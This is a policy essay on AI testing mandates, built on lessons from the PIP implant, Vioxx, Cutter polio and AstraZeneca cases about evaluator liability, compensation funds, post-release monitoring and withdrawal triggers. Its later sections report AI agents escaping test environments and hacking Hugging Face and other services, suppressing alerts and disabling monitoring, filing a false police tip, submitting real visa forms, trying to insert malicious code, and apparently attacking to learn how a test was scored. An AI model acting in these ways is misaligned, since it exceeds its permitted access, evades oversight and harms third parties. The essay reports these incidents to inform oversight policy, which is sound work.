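Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had her implants removed, sued TÜV for €40,000, arguing that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have exposed the fraud. The German courts asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, what a certifier had to check. It answered in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) that certifiers had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine implants or read business records. But if they had evidence that a device might break the rules, they had to take all the steps needed to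 meet their obligations. The court added that certification exists to protect patients, and left national law to determine when patients could claim damages. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then rejected Schmitt's claim.

French courts disagreed for a decade over whether TÜV was liable. The Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) recounts that a commercial court in Toulon first held TÜV liable in 2013. DW's *German TÜV 'not at fault' for faulty implants* (2015) reports that an appeal court reversed this two years later, finding that TÜV had "fulfilled its obligations". About 1,700 women then faced repaying their compensation, until France's highest court, the Cour de cassation, overturned the appeal ruling in 2018, according to AP.

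Later rulings mostly went against TÜV but differed on whom it owed and for which years. In February 2021, the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021) announced that the court had accepted claims from 13,456 women and rejected those of 6,205 who could not prove they had the certified model. Three months later, the Paris court limited TÜV's liability to September 2006 through April 2010, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP*. Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023) reports awards averaging €16,555 each to 13 women.

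The Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (May 2023) upheld the finding that TÜV was at fault. TÜV's auditors had checked PIP's purchasing department from November 2004. According to the records, PIP bought none of the approved Nusil gel in 2004, although it made about 20,000 implants that year. PIP deleted its purchases of the illegal gel from the database but had not faked purchases of Nusil gel. Its staff hid the illegal gel only when they learned that an audit was coming, so a surprise visit would have exposed the fraud.

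But the court cancelled the award of damages because the appeal judges had made TÜV responsible from April 2001, before the fraud began and more than three years before the auditors could have spotted the missing purchases. The court sent the dates and damages to an appeal court in Lyon to decide, and TÜV or the women could appeal that judgment too. The ruling came 13 years after the fraud was discovered.

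### How much liability an evaluator can bear

The French courts held TÜV responsible for overlooking an obvious anomaly in records it was already checking. An AI evaluator could make the same kind of mistake if it overlooked evidence in its own logs that the developer had switched models halfway through testing, or if nobody read a transcript that contained a successful attack. Liability for such mistakes is much narrower than liability for every hazard an evaluator misses.

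Wider liability would probably drive most evaluators out of the market. Suppose an evaluator earns $600,000 for testing a model that has a 1% chance of passing and then causing $2 billion in harm. If the evaluator had to pay 5% of that harm regardless of fault, its expected liability would be $1 million, more than its fee. It would have to raise its prices sharply or find other work. Evaluators that stayed might fail every doubtful model to protect themselves.

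Vaccine makers faced a similar calculation in the early 1980s. Lawsuits over the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough led two of its three American manufacturers to leave the market. The third estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales.

Complete immunity would instead let a careless evaluator save money on every test without paying for any of the consequences. Random assignment and back-checks reduce this danger, since an evaluator with poor results can lose work even if nobody sues it. But back-checks catch carelessness only in the sample of tests that are rechecked. Lawsuits also give victims access to internal records that a regulator might prefer to keep private.

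Brundage and colleagues propose a compromise in which good-faith auditing gets legal protection if the auditor follows established best practice and no liability gap results. A mandate could make evaluators liable for skipping a required step or ignoring clear evidence of a hazard, and protect them if they did the work properly but still missed something. It could also cap what they owe for ordinary negligence. Germany caps the liability of a listed company's auditor at €16 million for ordinary negligence but sets no limit for gross negligence.

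Capping an AI evaluator's liability at $10 million would make it insurable. If there is a 1% chance that a model that passes will cause a disaster, and a 20% chance that a court would then find the evaluator careless, the expected payout is at most $20,000, or about 3% of a $600,000 fee. Evaluators should have to carry this insurance before they may test any model. European law already requires certifiers of medical devices to be insured, unless the state covers their liability.

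Such a cap leaves victims far short of $2 billion, so evaluator liability is mainly a way to keep evaluators careful. It also discourages candour, because an evaluator's lawyers will tell it to admit nothing when it faces a lawsuit, although Kim and colleagues found that false denials look dishonest. Victims who can be compensated without proving the evaluator's fault have less reason to sue, which makes it easier for the evaluator to explain what it got wrong.

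### Suing the government over a pass

If government staff test a model and pass it, people the model later harms may want to sue the government. Governments generally decide when people can sue them. In the United States, the Federal Tort Claims Act allows many negligence claims against federal agencies but excludes claims over discretionary decisions, so that judges don't second-guess policy.

The Supreme Court explained the limits of that exclusion in *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988). Kevan Berkovitz was two months old in 1979 when he received an oral polio vaccine made by Lederle Laboratories. The vaccine gave him polio, which left him almost completely paralysed and unable to breathe without a respirator. His family alleged that one federal agency had licensed the vaccine without first receiving the safety test data its own regulations required, and that another had released his batch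 although it did not meet the standards.

A unanimous court rejected the government's argument that licensing and releasing vaccines were discretionary, because an official has no discretion to ignore a mandatory step. The family could therefore sue over a licence issued without the required data or without any finding that the vaccine met the standards. If officials had received the data and judged it wrongly, the family's right to sue would depend on whether that judgement involved policy or only applied fixed scientific standards. The ruling let the lawsuit continue without deciding whether the allegations were true. In later cases over the same vaccine, federal courts held the government liable for approving batches in breach of its own rules.

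For an AI mandate, this means the wording of the rules determines when the state pays. If the law requires evaluators to test for biological hazards with the safeguards switched off, a pass issued without that test could expose the government to claims. If it requires only "appropriate" testing, almost anything the evaluators do counts as discretion. Agencies will therefore be tempted to write vague rules. A legislature can prevent this by listing the essential steps in the law and leaving officials discretion over how to weigh the results.

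That division is also fair to the officials. Voters can judge an official's policy decision to knowingly accept a risk for the sake of a model's benefits, but an official who never received the test results made no such decision. Taxpayers would pay in either case, though, and suing the government can take as long as suing TÜV.

### Funds that pay without proof of fault

A no-fault fund pays injured people without making them prove that anyone was careless. Congress created one for vaccines in 1986, after lawsuits had driven manufacturers away, and it began taking claims in 1988. A vaccine tax funds the programme, at 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. If someone suffers an injury listed in an official table within the time limit the table sets, the programme presumes that the vaccine caused it. Awards cover medical costs and lost earnings, plus up to $250,000 for pain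 and suffering.

People must normally go through the programme before suing the manufacturer of a covered vaccine. They can reject its decision and go to court, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2011 that they cannot sue over a vaccine's design. The programme has paid more than $5 billion, though contested claims often take years.

A separate American fund for emergency products shows how such a scheme can disappoint people. Those who blamed a COVID-19 vaccine for an injury had to use this fund, which had a one-year deadline, a stricter standard of proof and no hearing before a judge. It protected manufacturers from lawsuits, but by mid-2024 it had found fewer than 100 of more than 13,000 claims eligible for payment.

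When France set up a scheme in 2011 for victims of Mediator, it kept the manufacturer, Servier, responsible for paying. Mediator was a diabetes drug that doctors also prescribed for weight loss, and it damaged heart valves. Experts at ONIAM, the public compensation office, decide whether the drug caused a patient's illness. Servier's *État des demandes de patients traitées dans le cadre de la procédure* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the experts had studied 9,800 files and blamed the drug in 3,997 of them, or 41%. Servier has three months from receiving ONIAM's opinion to make an offer, and had made 4,329 offers through this procedure. Despite this deadline, Servier was still making offers 15 years after the scheme began, because the experts must first establish the cause of each illness.

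An AI fund would face that difficulty only in some cases. If investigators establish that criminals used a particular model to shut down a water system, everyone the shutdown injured could qualify at once. But a person whose delusions deepened over months of conversations with a chatbot would need an individual medical assessment, and the fund would have to decide how much the model contributed.

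### Whether fast payment preserves acceptance

There is very little evidence that people tolerate a failure more readily if the victims receive money within weeks, though it seems plausible. The American vaccine injury compensation programme helped keep manufacturers in the market, but nobody ran a comparison that could show whether it kept parents willing to vaccinate. Vaccination rates alone can't show this, because they also depend on school rules, free vaccines and news about disease outbreaks. Some opponents of vaccines cite the programme's payments as proof that vaccines are dangerous and its limits on lawsuits as proof that companies are above the law.

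Within days of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, insurers were paying evacuated families' living expenses with few questions asked. American support for building nuclear plants still fell. That is discouraging, but the evidence is again weak, because support might have fallen further without the payments and worries about reactors had little to do with living expenses.

Researchers could use a survey experiment to test whether paying victims quickly helps preserve the mandate's legitimacy. Everyone would read about the same AI disaster, and randomly chosen groups would then read that victims were paid within 60 days, that they were suing the developer, or that a compliance defence had blocked their claims. The researchers would ask each group whether the evaluator should still decide about the next model. Paying victims quickly is worthwhile even if it does nothing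 for legitimacy, but the experiment would show how far a legislature could rely on it to preserve legitimacy.

A fund that replaces the developer's liability would weaken the incentive to test, just as a complete compliance defence does. A fund can preserve that incentive if it pays victims first and then recovers the money from whoever was responsible. In the earlier example, the developer would still face an expected cost of $60 million without the extra tests and $40 million with them. Victims would not have to wait for the lawsuit between the fund and the developer, and they could still sue for losses the fund did not cover.

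Suppose, using invented figures, that a failure is expected every five years and the fund pays out $500 million each time. Before any recoveries, a levy of $100 million a year would cover that, or about $17 million each for six developers. If a failure happened in the first year, the state would have to lend the fund the money it hadn't yet collected. For much larger disasters, a legislature could copy the American nuclear industry, where each operator carries its own insurance and must contribute to a shared pool after a serious accident at any plant. The insurance and the pool together provide about $16 billion. Developers would then have a financial reason to worry about the safety of one another's models.

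## Watch released models and set the triggers for withdrawal

Fewer victims need compensation if someone notices the harm early and stops it. Pre-release tests can't do this alone, because they miss some rare hazards and can't cover later updates or new tools. Drug regulators have the same problem. Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. They reported in 2017 that 71 of the drugs (32%) later had a safety withdrawal, a new black-box warning or a public safety alert, typically about four years after approval.

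A testing mandate therefore needs a second stage after release, in which developers report incidents, monitors track how people use the model, and evaluators repeat key tests after significant updates. The law also sets in advance which findings lead to restriction or withdrawal. The FDA was collecting reports of drug side effects long before it approved the painkiller Vioxx, but it had no agreed point at which it had to act.

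### How Vioxx stayed on sale for five years

Merck designed Vioxx to spare arthritis patients the stomach bleeding that older painkillers can cause, and the FDA approved it in May 1999. In March 2000 Merck received the results of a trial called VIGOR, in which about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis had taken either Vioxx, at twice the usual maximum dose for long-term use, or an older painkiller called naproxen. The Vioxx group had half as many serious stomach problems but 20 heart attacks, compared with four in the naproxen group. The published paper included only 17 of the 20, because Merck had stopped counting heart problems a month before it stopped counting stomach problems.

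Merck attributed the difference to naproxen protecting the heart, as aspirin does. Nobody in VIGOR took a placebo, so the trial could not rule this out. But if Vioxx was harmless, naproxen must have prevented four out of five heart attacks, whereas aspirin prevents fewer than half. Merck also pointed to other trials in which Vioxx looked no worse than a placebo, but it never completed a trial designed to settle the question.

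In September 2001 the FDA reprimanded Merck for playing down the heart attacks in its promotion. The label did not mention VIGOR's results until April 2002, and then only under "precautions", a less prominent heading than "warnings". The FDA had no power to order new wording, so it had to negotiate with Merck for more than a year.

The decisive evidence came from a trial that compared Vioxx with a placebo in about 2,600 patients to see whether the drug prevented bowel polyps. Heart attacks, strokes and other clotting problems affected 46 people on Vioxx and 26 on the placebo. Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004, after about 20 million Americans had taken it.

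Later that year, Peter Jüni and colleagues pooled 18 Vioxx trials in the order they finished. They calculated that by the end of 2000, patients on Vioxx were already having heart attacks at 2.3 times the rate of other patients, and they found no sign that the excess depended on whether Vioxx was compared with naproxen. Merck disputed the analysis. Still, the FDA could have kept such a running total at the time and decided beforehand what total would require action.

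### The estimates and the testimony

Nobody can count Vioxx's victims one by one, because a heart attack caused by a drug looks like any other. David Graham, a scientist in the FDA's drug safety office, estimated the number from how many people took the drug, how often such patients normally have heart attacks, and how much Vioxx raised the risk:

extra cases = years of use × normal yearly risk × (relative risk − 1)

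Graham's team estimated nearly 28,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States, using the relative risk in the records of Kaiser Permanente, a large Californian health insurer. Graham put the number at 88,000 to 139,000 using the higher risks in Merck's own trials. The estimates differ so much partly because a relative risk of 2 implies twice as many extra cases as a relative risk of 1.5.

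Graham presented both estimates to the Senate Finance Committee in November 2004 and called the FDA "incapable of protecting America against another Vioxx". He testified that managers had pressed him to soften his conclusions about high doses, and that the office that approved a drug was usually the biggest obstacle to acting on its dangers. Sandra Kweder, that office's deputy director, defended the agency's handling of Vioxx at the same hearing.

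Graham also named five other drugs that worried him. Two, Bextra and Meridia, later left the American market over safety concerns. Another, the cholesterol drug Crestor, is still widely used. Someone whose job is to look for harm will give some warnings that others think are too strong. In February 2005, an FDA advisory committee voted 17 to 15 to allow even Vioxx to return, although Merck never brought it back.

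### Whether the body that granted the pass should withdraw it

*The Future of Drug Safety* (2006), a report the FDA requested from the Institute of Medicine, found that the staff who monitored drugs after approval had much lower standing than those who approved them. The monitoring staff belonged to a far smaller office and acted as consultants. The approval office decided whether to act on their warnings, even though acting could mean admitting a mistake. Companies had also not yet started about two-thirds of the follow-up studies they had promised the FDA.

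The institute recommended that the two offices share authority over safety decisions after approval. Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Dodd had gone further and proposed a separate centre within the FDA to monitor drugs on the market.

In 2007 Congress gave the FDA power to require safety studies after approval, order label changes, restrict how doctors use a risky drug, and fine companies that do not comply. Congress did not create the separate centre. The FDA later agreed internally that the monitoring staff should have an equal voice with the approval office, but the approval office kept most of the formal authority.

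There is a good argument for letting the body that approved a product decide whether to withdraw it. That body knows the product best and can weigh a new hazard against the benefits, whereas a body that handles only harm gets no credit for keeping a useful product available. But withdrawing a product can look like admitting a mistake, which discourages the body that approved it. AI evaluators would face the same pressure, since the public may take each withdrawal as proof that they missed a hazard.

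An AI mandate could let a monitoring unit with its own budget restrict a model for 14 days without the original evaluators' consent. A different team, drawn by lot, would retest the model during that time. The official who can refuse releases would then make the longer-term decision, with the same requirements for published reasons and court review as for a refusal. The original evaluators would give evidence but have no veto.

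### Monitoring needs a denominator

The 2007 law also required the FDA to build, by 2012, a system that could search the records of 100 million patients. In that system, called Sentinel, insurers and health systems keep their own records, run the FDA's queries on them and mostly return only totals. The FDA used a pilot version after doctors reported many cases of serious bleeding among patients taking a new blood thinner, Pradaxa. The data showed that bleeding was no more common with Pradaxa than with warfarin, the older drug. Doctors had probably been quicker to report bleeding when the drug was new. A later study of older patients, led by Graham, found more bleeding in the gut with Pradaxa, but less in the brain.

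AI incident reports have the same weakness. Fifty reports about one model and five about another may only mean that the first has ten times as many users. A regulator could copy Sentinel by sending every developer the same query, such as how many accounts got past the safeguards on biological weapons last month. Developers would search their own logs and return only totals, so the government would not have to collect private conversations.

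But the developers would be reporting on themselves, so evaluators should check their reports with planted cases. Suppose evaluators secretly run 50 harmful conversations through ordinary accounts and the developer's monitoring finds 30. The monitoring is catching about 60% of harmful conversations, so if the developer also reports 12 real cases, the true number is probably nearer 20. Evaluators could plant the conversations through covert tests like the GAO's.

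Rare events also take a lot of work to find. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes Anthropic's search for models that had reached the real internet during supposedly closed tests. If its filter had wrongly flagged one transcript in 100,000, staff would have had to check about 4,800 false alarms to find four real cases. Models may also interfere with the monitoring. According to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in October that AI agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Developers should therefore store logs where the model cannot alter them.

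Updates need separate checks, so evaluators could rerun a small fixed set of tests on every update and start a full retest if the results fell outside the limits stated in the pass. An evaluation at least every 120 days, as in the Massachusetts proposal, would also catch gradual changes that no single update made obvious.

### What developers must report

| Rule | What counts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
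| California, S.B. 53, in force since January 2026 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Essentially the same | 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315, from January 2027 | Essentially the same | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe one occurred; 24 hours for imminent danger |
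| European Union, AI Act | A "serious incident" | Without undue delay; the voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| US federal, announced October 2026 | "Incidents involving their models" | Immediately |

The state definitions are narrow. Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version that left the state Senate, lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

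- someone tampers with or steals a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage)
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour

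The Senate version also exempts incident reports from the state's freedom of information law. The public would get an annual summary with the names removed, starting in 2029.

*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) concludes that no model's escape from its test environment has clearly met the states' definition. That includes the most serious escape, in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. California officials decided the hack fell below their threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The state's attorney general has since sued OpenAI over the hack, alleging a public nuisance.

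The EU's definition of a serious incident covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face hack to the EU's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. But Fischer and Presta point out that it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the hack. The European Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it isn't binding.

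The American federal requirement is the broadest and the vaguest. On 9 October 2026 the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Jay Clayton chairs, announced that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. The full statement, quoted in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), describes the process as "not optional" but includes no penalty. The task force has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026), so it can't create a binding rule alone. One of its leaders, Emil Michael, has threatened uncooperative companies with export controls (The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*) and is also designing the reporting system.

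A week later three federal agencies published voluntary guidance with better definitions. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that a "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and compromises the controls its operator had set, even if no outsider is affected. A near-miss is an event that creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. A jailbreak, in which a person tricks the model, does not count as a control incident.

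GovAI wants mandatory reporting of near-misses, including those during training, testing and internal use. A regulator that learns only of deaths and billion-dollar losses will get no early warning. But a candid report gives plaintiffs evidence against the developer. American aviation has dealt with this problem since the 1970s by having NASA collect confidential reports, and the FAA usually waives penalties for people who promptly report their own unintentional violations. An AI mandate could similarly keep near-miss reports out of court, as long as victims could still obtain the underlying logs.

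### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 9 October Anthropic disclosed several unintended actions that its models had taken on real websites. One occurred on 18 July and involved Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that had by then been on sale for about nine months. In an automated exercise, the model was inventing tasks on randomly selected web pages and carrying them out when it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. It filled in the tip form, claiming to have seen someone "matching the description", although the page contained no description. Anthropic had told it not to log in, enter personal data or buy anything, but had not ruled out submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

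The tip did little damage. The police found it marked as spam in the website's records, and nobody had forwarded it to them (Anderson, 2026, *After Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip*). But they learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, and they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Most of that delay was the roughly ten weeks Anthropic took to notice the tip, in late September. It told the police a week or two later. The American state deadlines start when the developer discovers an incident or has reason to suspect one, so a 72-hour rule would have brought the news forward by days rather than months. None of the state definitions would have covered the tip anyway, because it injured nobody and did not deceive Anthropic. It may not even be a control incident, since Anthropic's instructions allowed form submissions.

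In a clearer control incident from the same disclosure, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website. Anthropic's models submitted 20 applications there, one in May and 19 in August, and the department processed none of them.

A mandate could deal with slow detection by requiring developers to search the logs of any model with internet access at least once a week. It should also require them to tell the affected organisation as soon as they tell the regulator. Fischer and Presta report that when an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Australia's Medicare system, OpenAI waited a month and then emailed a general public inbox.

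Anthropic voluntarily switched off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behaviour. But it had to choose that response after the event, and a less careful developer could have done nothing.

### Choose the triggers before release

Officials who decide case by case can always find a reason to wait for more data. With Vioxx, one plausible explanation delayed action for years. The June 2026 shutdown of Fable 5, by contrast, was unpredictable because nobody outside the government knew what finding would trigger it. Publishing the triggers before release makes both long delays and unexpected shutdowns less likely.

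Suppose that a pass allows for two confirmed incidents of some moderate kind each month, such as a model deleting a customer's files. Chance alone will produce some worse months. If incidents occur independently, the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events, gives these figures:

| Incidents in a month that set off the trigger | Chance of a false alarm within two years | Average wait if the true rate rises to six a month |
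|---|---|---|
| 6 | 33% | 1.8 months |
| 8 | 3% | 3.9 months |
| 10 | 0.1% | 12 months |

A low trigger responds quickly but often raises false alarms, so it should lead to a minor step, such as a retest. A restriction that disrupts thousands of customers needs a higher trigger. The number of incidents allowed must also grow with use, or a popular model will set off the trigger simply by gaining users. For disasters, one confirmed case should be enough to set it off.

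| Finding | Automatic response |
|---|---|
| Six moderate incidents in a month | Evaluators retest the model within 14 days |
| Eight moderate incidents in a month | The developer switches off the tool or feature involved |
| A repeat test exceeds a limit stated in the pass | Only vetted customers keep access until the developer fixes the hazard |
| One confirmed case of substantial help with a mass-casualty attack | The developer suspends the model for up to 14 days while evaluators investigate |
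| The developer hides an incident or a major update | The pass lapses |

The numbers are invented, and evaluators would have to revise them as they learned what was normal. A developer will often have another explanation for a bad result, as Merck did, and sometimes that explanation will be right. The restriction should stay in place while the developer tests it, because otherwise the developer would benefit from never running the test. The evaluators should have a deadline for judging the result.

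Withdrawing a model also harms people who depend on it. A hospital that uses one to sort urgent referrals could lose that service within minutes. Developers should therefore keep the previous version ready to take over, unless it has the same hazard.

### Models that nobody can recall

All of this assumes that the model runs on computers its developer controls. If the developer has published the weights, anyone can download the model, run it privately and train away its refusals. The developer can stop distributing it, and websites and cloud companies can remove their copies, but nobody can delete the copies on private machines or monitor their use, so the government may learn of a hazard only from its victims.

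*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes a June 2026 demonstration at the University of Toronto in which publicly available models powered a computer worm that changed its strategy as it spread between devices. The paper argues for independent incident reporting that covers open models and the agents people build with them. Such reports can't recall a released model, but defenders can learn from them which software to repair first.

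A mandate therefore has to require more before a developer publishes a model's weights. Evaluators should test the model with its safeguards removed, since some users will remove them. The developer could also offer the model only through its own servers for the first six months, when it can still withdraw the model, and publish the weights only if nothing has triggered a withdrawal. That would delay researchers and small companies that need their own copies, so a legislature could exempt models whose dangerous capabilities are no greater than those of open models already available.

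## Respond to a failure and investigate it

Suspending a model stops further harm, but people will also ask why it passed testing and why they should trust the next passing result. The closest precedent is a polio vaccine that met the government's testing rules in 1955 but paralysed children. Vaccination resumed within weeks.

### The Cutter vaccine

On 12 April 1955, scientists announced that a trial involving about 1.8 million American schoolchildren had shown Jonas Salk's polio vaccine to be effective. The same day, the federal government licensed five companies to sell it. Each company made the vaccine by killing live poliovirus with formaldehyde. During the trial, the manufacturer, Salk's laboratory and the government had all tested each batch. After licensing, each company tested samples of every batch and sent the government a written record, and federal scientists mostly checked those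 records.

Some vaccine from Cutter Laboratories, a Californian company, passed the required tests although it contained live virus. Reports of paralysed children reached Washington on 25 and 26 April. On 27 April, 15 days after licensing, Surgeon General Leonard Scheele asked Cutter to recall its vaccine, and the company did so that day. By then about 400,000 people had received it. On 7 May Scheele suspended the national programme while inspectors checked every manufacturer. He began releasing vaccine again about a week later, one company at a time.

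Paul Offit, a vaccine scientist who wrote a history of the incident, counts 51 vaccinated children left permanently paralysed and five who died. The virus also spread to their families and neighbours, paralysing another 113 people and killing five. Other counts differ slightly.

The tests missed the virus partly because they sampled too little vaccine. Some virus had also survived inside clumps of debris that the formaldehyde could not penetrate. But there had been warnings. Cutter had found live virus in several earlier batches and discarded them, and no rule required it to tell the government. Bernice Eddy, a government scientist, had seen Cutter samples paralyse monkeys in 1954. She told her superior, who did not tell the committee that recommended the licences.

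Officials then changed the tests and the agency. Manufacturers had to filter out the clumps, test larger samples and show that they could make safe batches consistently. The small federal laboratory responsible for vaccines became a separate division with several times the staff. The cabinet secretary who had signed the licences and the director of the National Institutes of Health both left office within months.

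No well-known poll used the same question about the vaccine before and after the incident, and vaccination numbers from 1955 are a poor measure of confidence because vaccine was scarce. Massachusetts kept its programme suspended through the summer, during one of its worst polio epidemics. But whatever confidence parents lost, most of them soon had their children vaccinated. By 1957, tens of millions of Americans had been vaccinated, and polio cases had fallen to about 5,500, from about 29,000 in 1955.

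Scheele could act quickly because the evidence was unusually clear. Paralysis often began in the arm that had received the injection, and almost all the early cases involved one company's vaccine. A new federal surveillance unit collected reports every day. So officials could tell parents what had gone wrong and what had changed. Parents also had a strong reason to return to vaccination, because polio had struck nearly 58,000 Americans in 1952.

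An AI evaluator may have none of these advantages. Few people fear going without the newest model as much as parents feared polio. Investigators may take months to trace a disaster to a particular model, and they may never fully explain why the model behaved as it did. Also, only particular batches of Cutter's vaccine were defective, whereas every copy of an AI model has the same flaw.

The recovery may also have depended partly on officials saying far less about another company, Wyeth, even though federal investigators found signs that one of its batches had caused paralysis too. An evaluator that tried this today would risk a second scandal, this time over what the public would see as dishonesty.

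### The AstraZeneca suspensions

In March 2021, European governments had to decide whether to pause AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine before they knew whether it was dangerous. Doctors had reported rare blood clots in people who had recently received it. Denmark, Norway and Iceland suspended the vaccine on 11 March, and Germany, France, Italy and Spain did so on 15 March. On 18 March the European Medicines Agency concluded that the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks, but said it could not rule out a link to the clots. Germany, France and Italy resumed using the vaccine the next day.

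The governments had good reason to worry. Doctors had reported 12 cases of a rare clot in the brain's veins among vaccinated people under 50, when the agency would have expected about 1.35 by chance. Under a Poisson distribution with that average, the probability of 12 or more cases is about one in 45 million. News coverage may have led doctors to look harder for clots, but that probably couldn't explain a ninefold excess. In April the agency listed the clots as a very rare side effect.

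Even so, confidence in the vaccine fell sharply. YouGov polled several countries in February and again in mid-March. The share of people who called the vaccine safe fell from 59% to 38% in Spain and from 54% to 36% in Italy. In Germany, the share who called it unsafe rose from 40% to 55%. In Britain, which never suspended it, 77% still called it safe.

The suspensions don't explain the whole difference. YouGov was already polling when the largest countries suspended the vaccine, so some respondents were reacting only to news of the clots. British people may also have been loyal to a vaccine developed at Oxford. And some governments confused people by changing their rules. Germany had a reason for each of its age limits, but it looked indecisive when it reversed them. It first reserved the vaccine for people under 65, because the trials had included few older people. At the end of March it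 reserved the vaccine for people over 60, because the clots mostly affected younger people.

The damage was mostly limited to one product. People's views of the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines changed little, and vaccination sped up that spring as supplies grew. Denmark never resumed using AstraZeneca's vaccine. Its health authority explained that infections were under control and it had other vaccines. By the autumn about three-quarters of Danes were fully vaccinated, a higher share than in Britain.

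A precautionary pause will probably reduce confidence in the product somewhat, and an evaluator can accept that if the warning is real. The polls measured confidence in the vaccine, not in the regulators, so they can't show whether pausing reduced trust in the regulators. The German and Danish cases suggest that a pause does the most damage when officials keep changing the rules and the least when people have a good alternative. It would help to announce at the start what finding would end the pause and when the next decision is due.

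Distrust might spread further after an AI model is paused, because people in experiments by Longoni and colleagues saw algorithms as similar to one another. An evaluator that leaves other models on sale should therefore explain which checks it used to decide they were unaffected.

### Two testing incidents in July 2026

Two AI testing incidents in July 2026 show how organisations explain themselves under pressure, though neither was a failure of a model that had passed mandated tests. In one, OpenAI was running its own tests. In the other, the UK AI Security Institute was testing models that developers had chosen to share. The institute has no legal power to demand access, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026).

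OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack when many of them left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed a breach in mid-July. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible, according to Reuters' *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing* (2026).

More came out over the following week. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about the incident on 23 July, and that the company promised a technical report the next day but gave no date for it. *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days* (Moon, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that the agent had been free for a week before OpenAI noticed. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the details for others in the industry to study, according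 to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*.

Late on 28 July, OpenAI added that its agents had also got into four accounts on four other companies' services. It was contacting the owners and had paused its own testing (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says rogue AI agent attack hit other companies*, 2026). In its later technical report, OpenAI also described agents communicating with one another in unexpected ways in May and causing an outage on an internal system in early July.

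OpenAI may not have known all this on 21 July, and publishing an incomplete account early is better than waiting. But outsiders couldn't tell whether the company was learning the facts slowly or releasing them slowly. A dated list of what it knew, what it was still checking and when it would next report would have helped them judge.

OpenAI let outsiders investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at the company by two METR staff and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. The investigators took no payment and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received impossible tasks, and the agents seem to have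 attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored.

The investigators published these findings on 26 August, six weeks after the attack. But their agreement with OpenAI excluded the earlier warning signs, the company's own investigation and its planned repairs. It also let OpenAI redact anything that was not already public, although Wijk and colleagues state that, except where noted, the company removed nothing important to their conclusions. They could therefore tell the public a great deal about what the agents did, but not whether OpenAI's staff should have stopped them sooner, which is what people will most want to know after a failure.

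The UK institute's incident began on 25 July. Three days later, its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system and stopped the tests within about an hour. UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, found that agents had taken 19 actions against real people or organisations, in 10 of 122 test runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project, but a person working on the project rejected it. The institute found no resulting harm.

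The institute acknowledged that it had deliberately left internet access on, had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran, and had not reconsidered the risk quickly enough as models improved. Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said that detecting such incidents afterwards would not be enough (Muncaster, 2026, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*).

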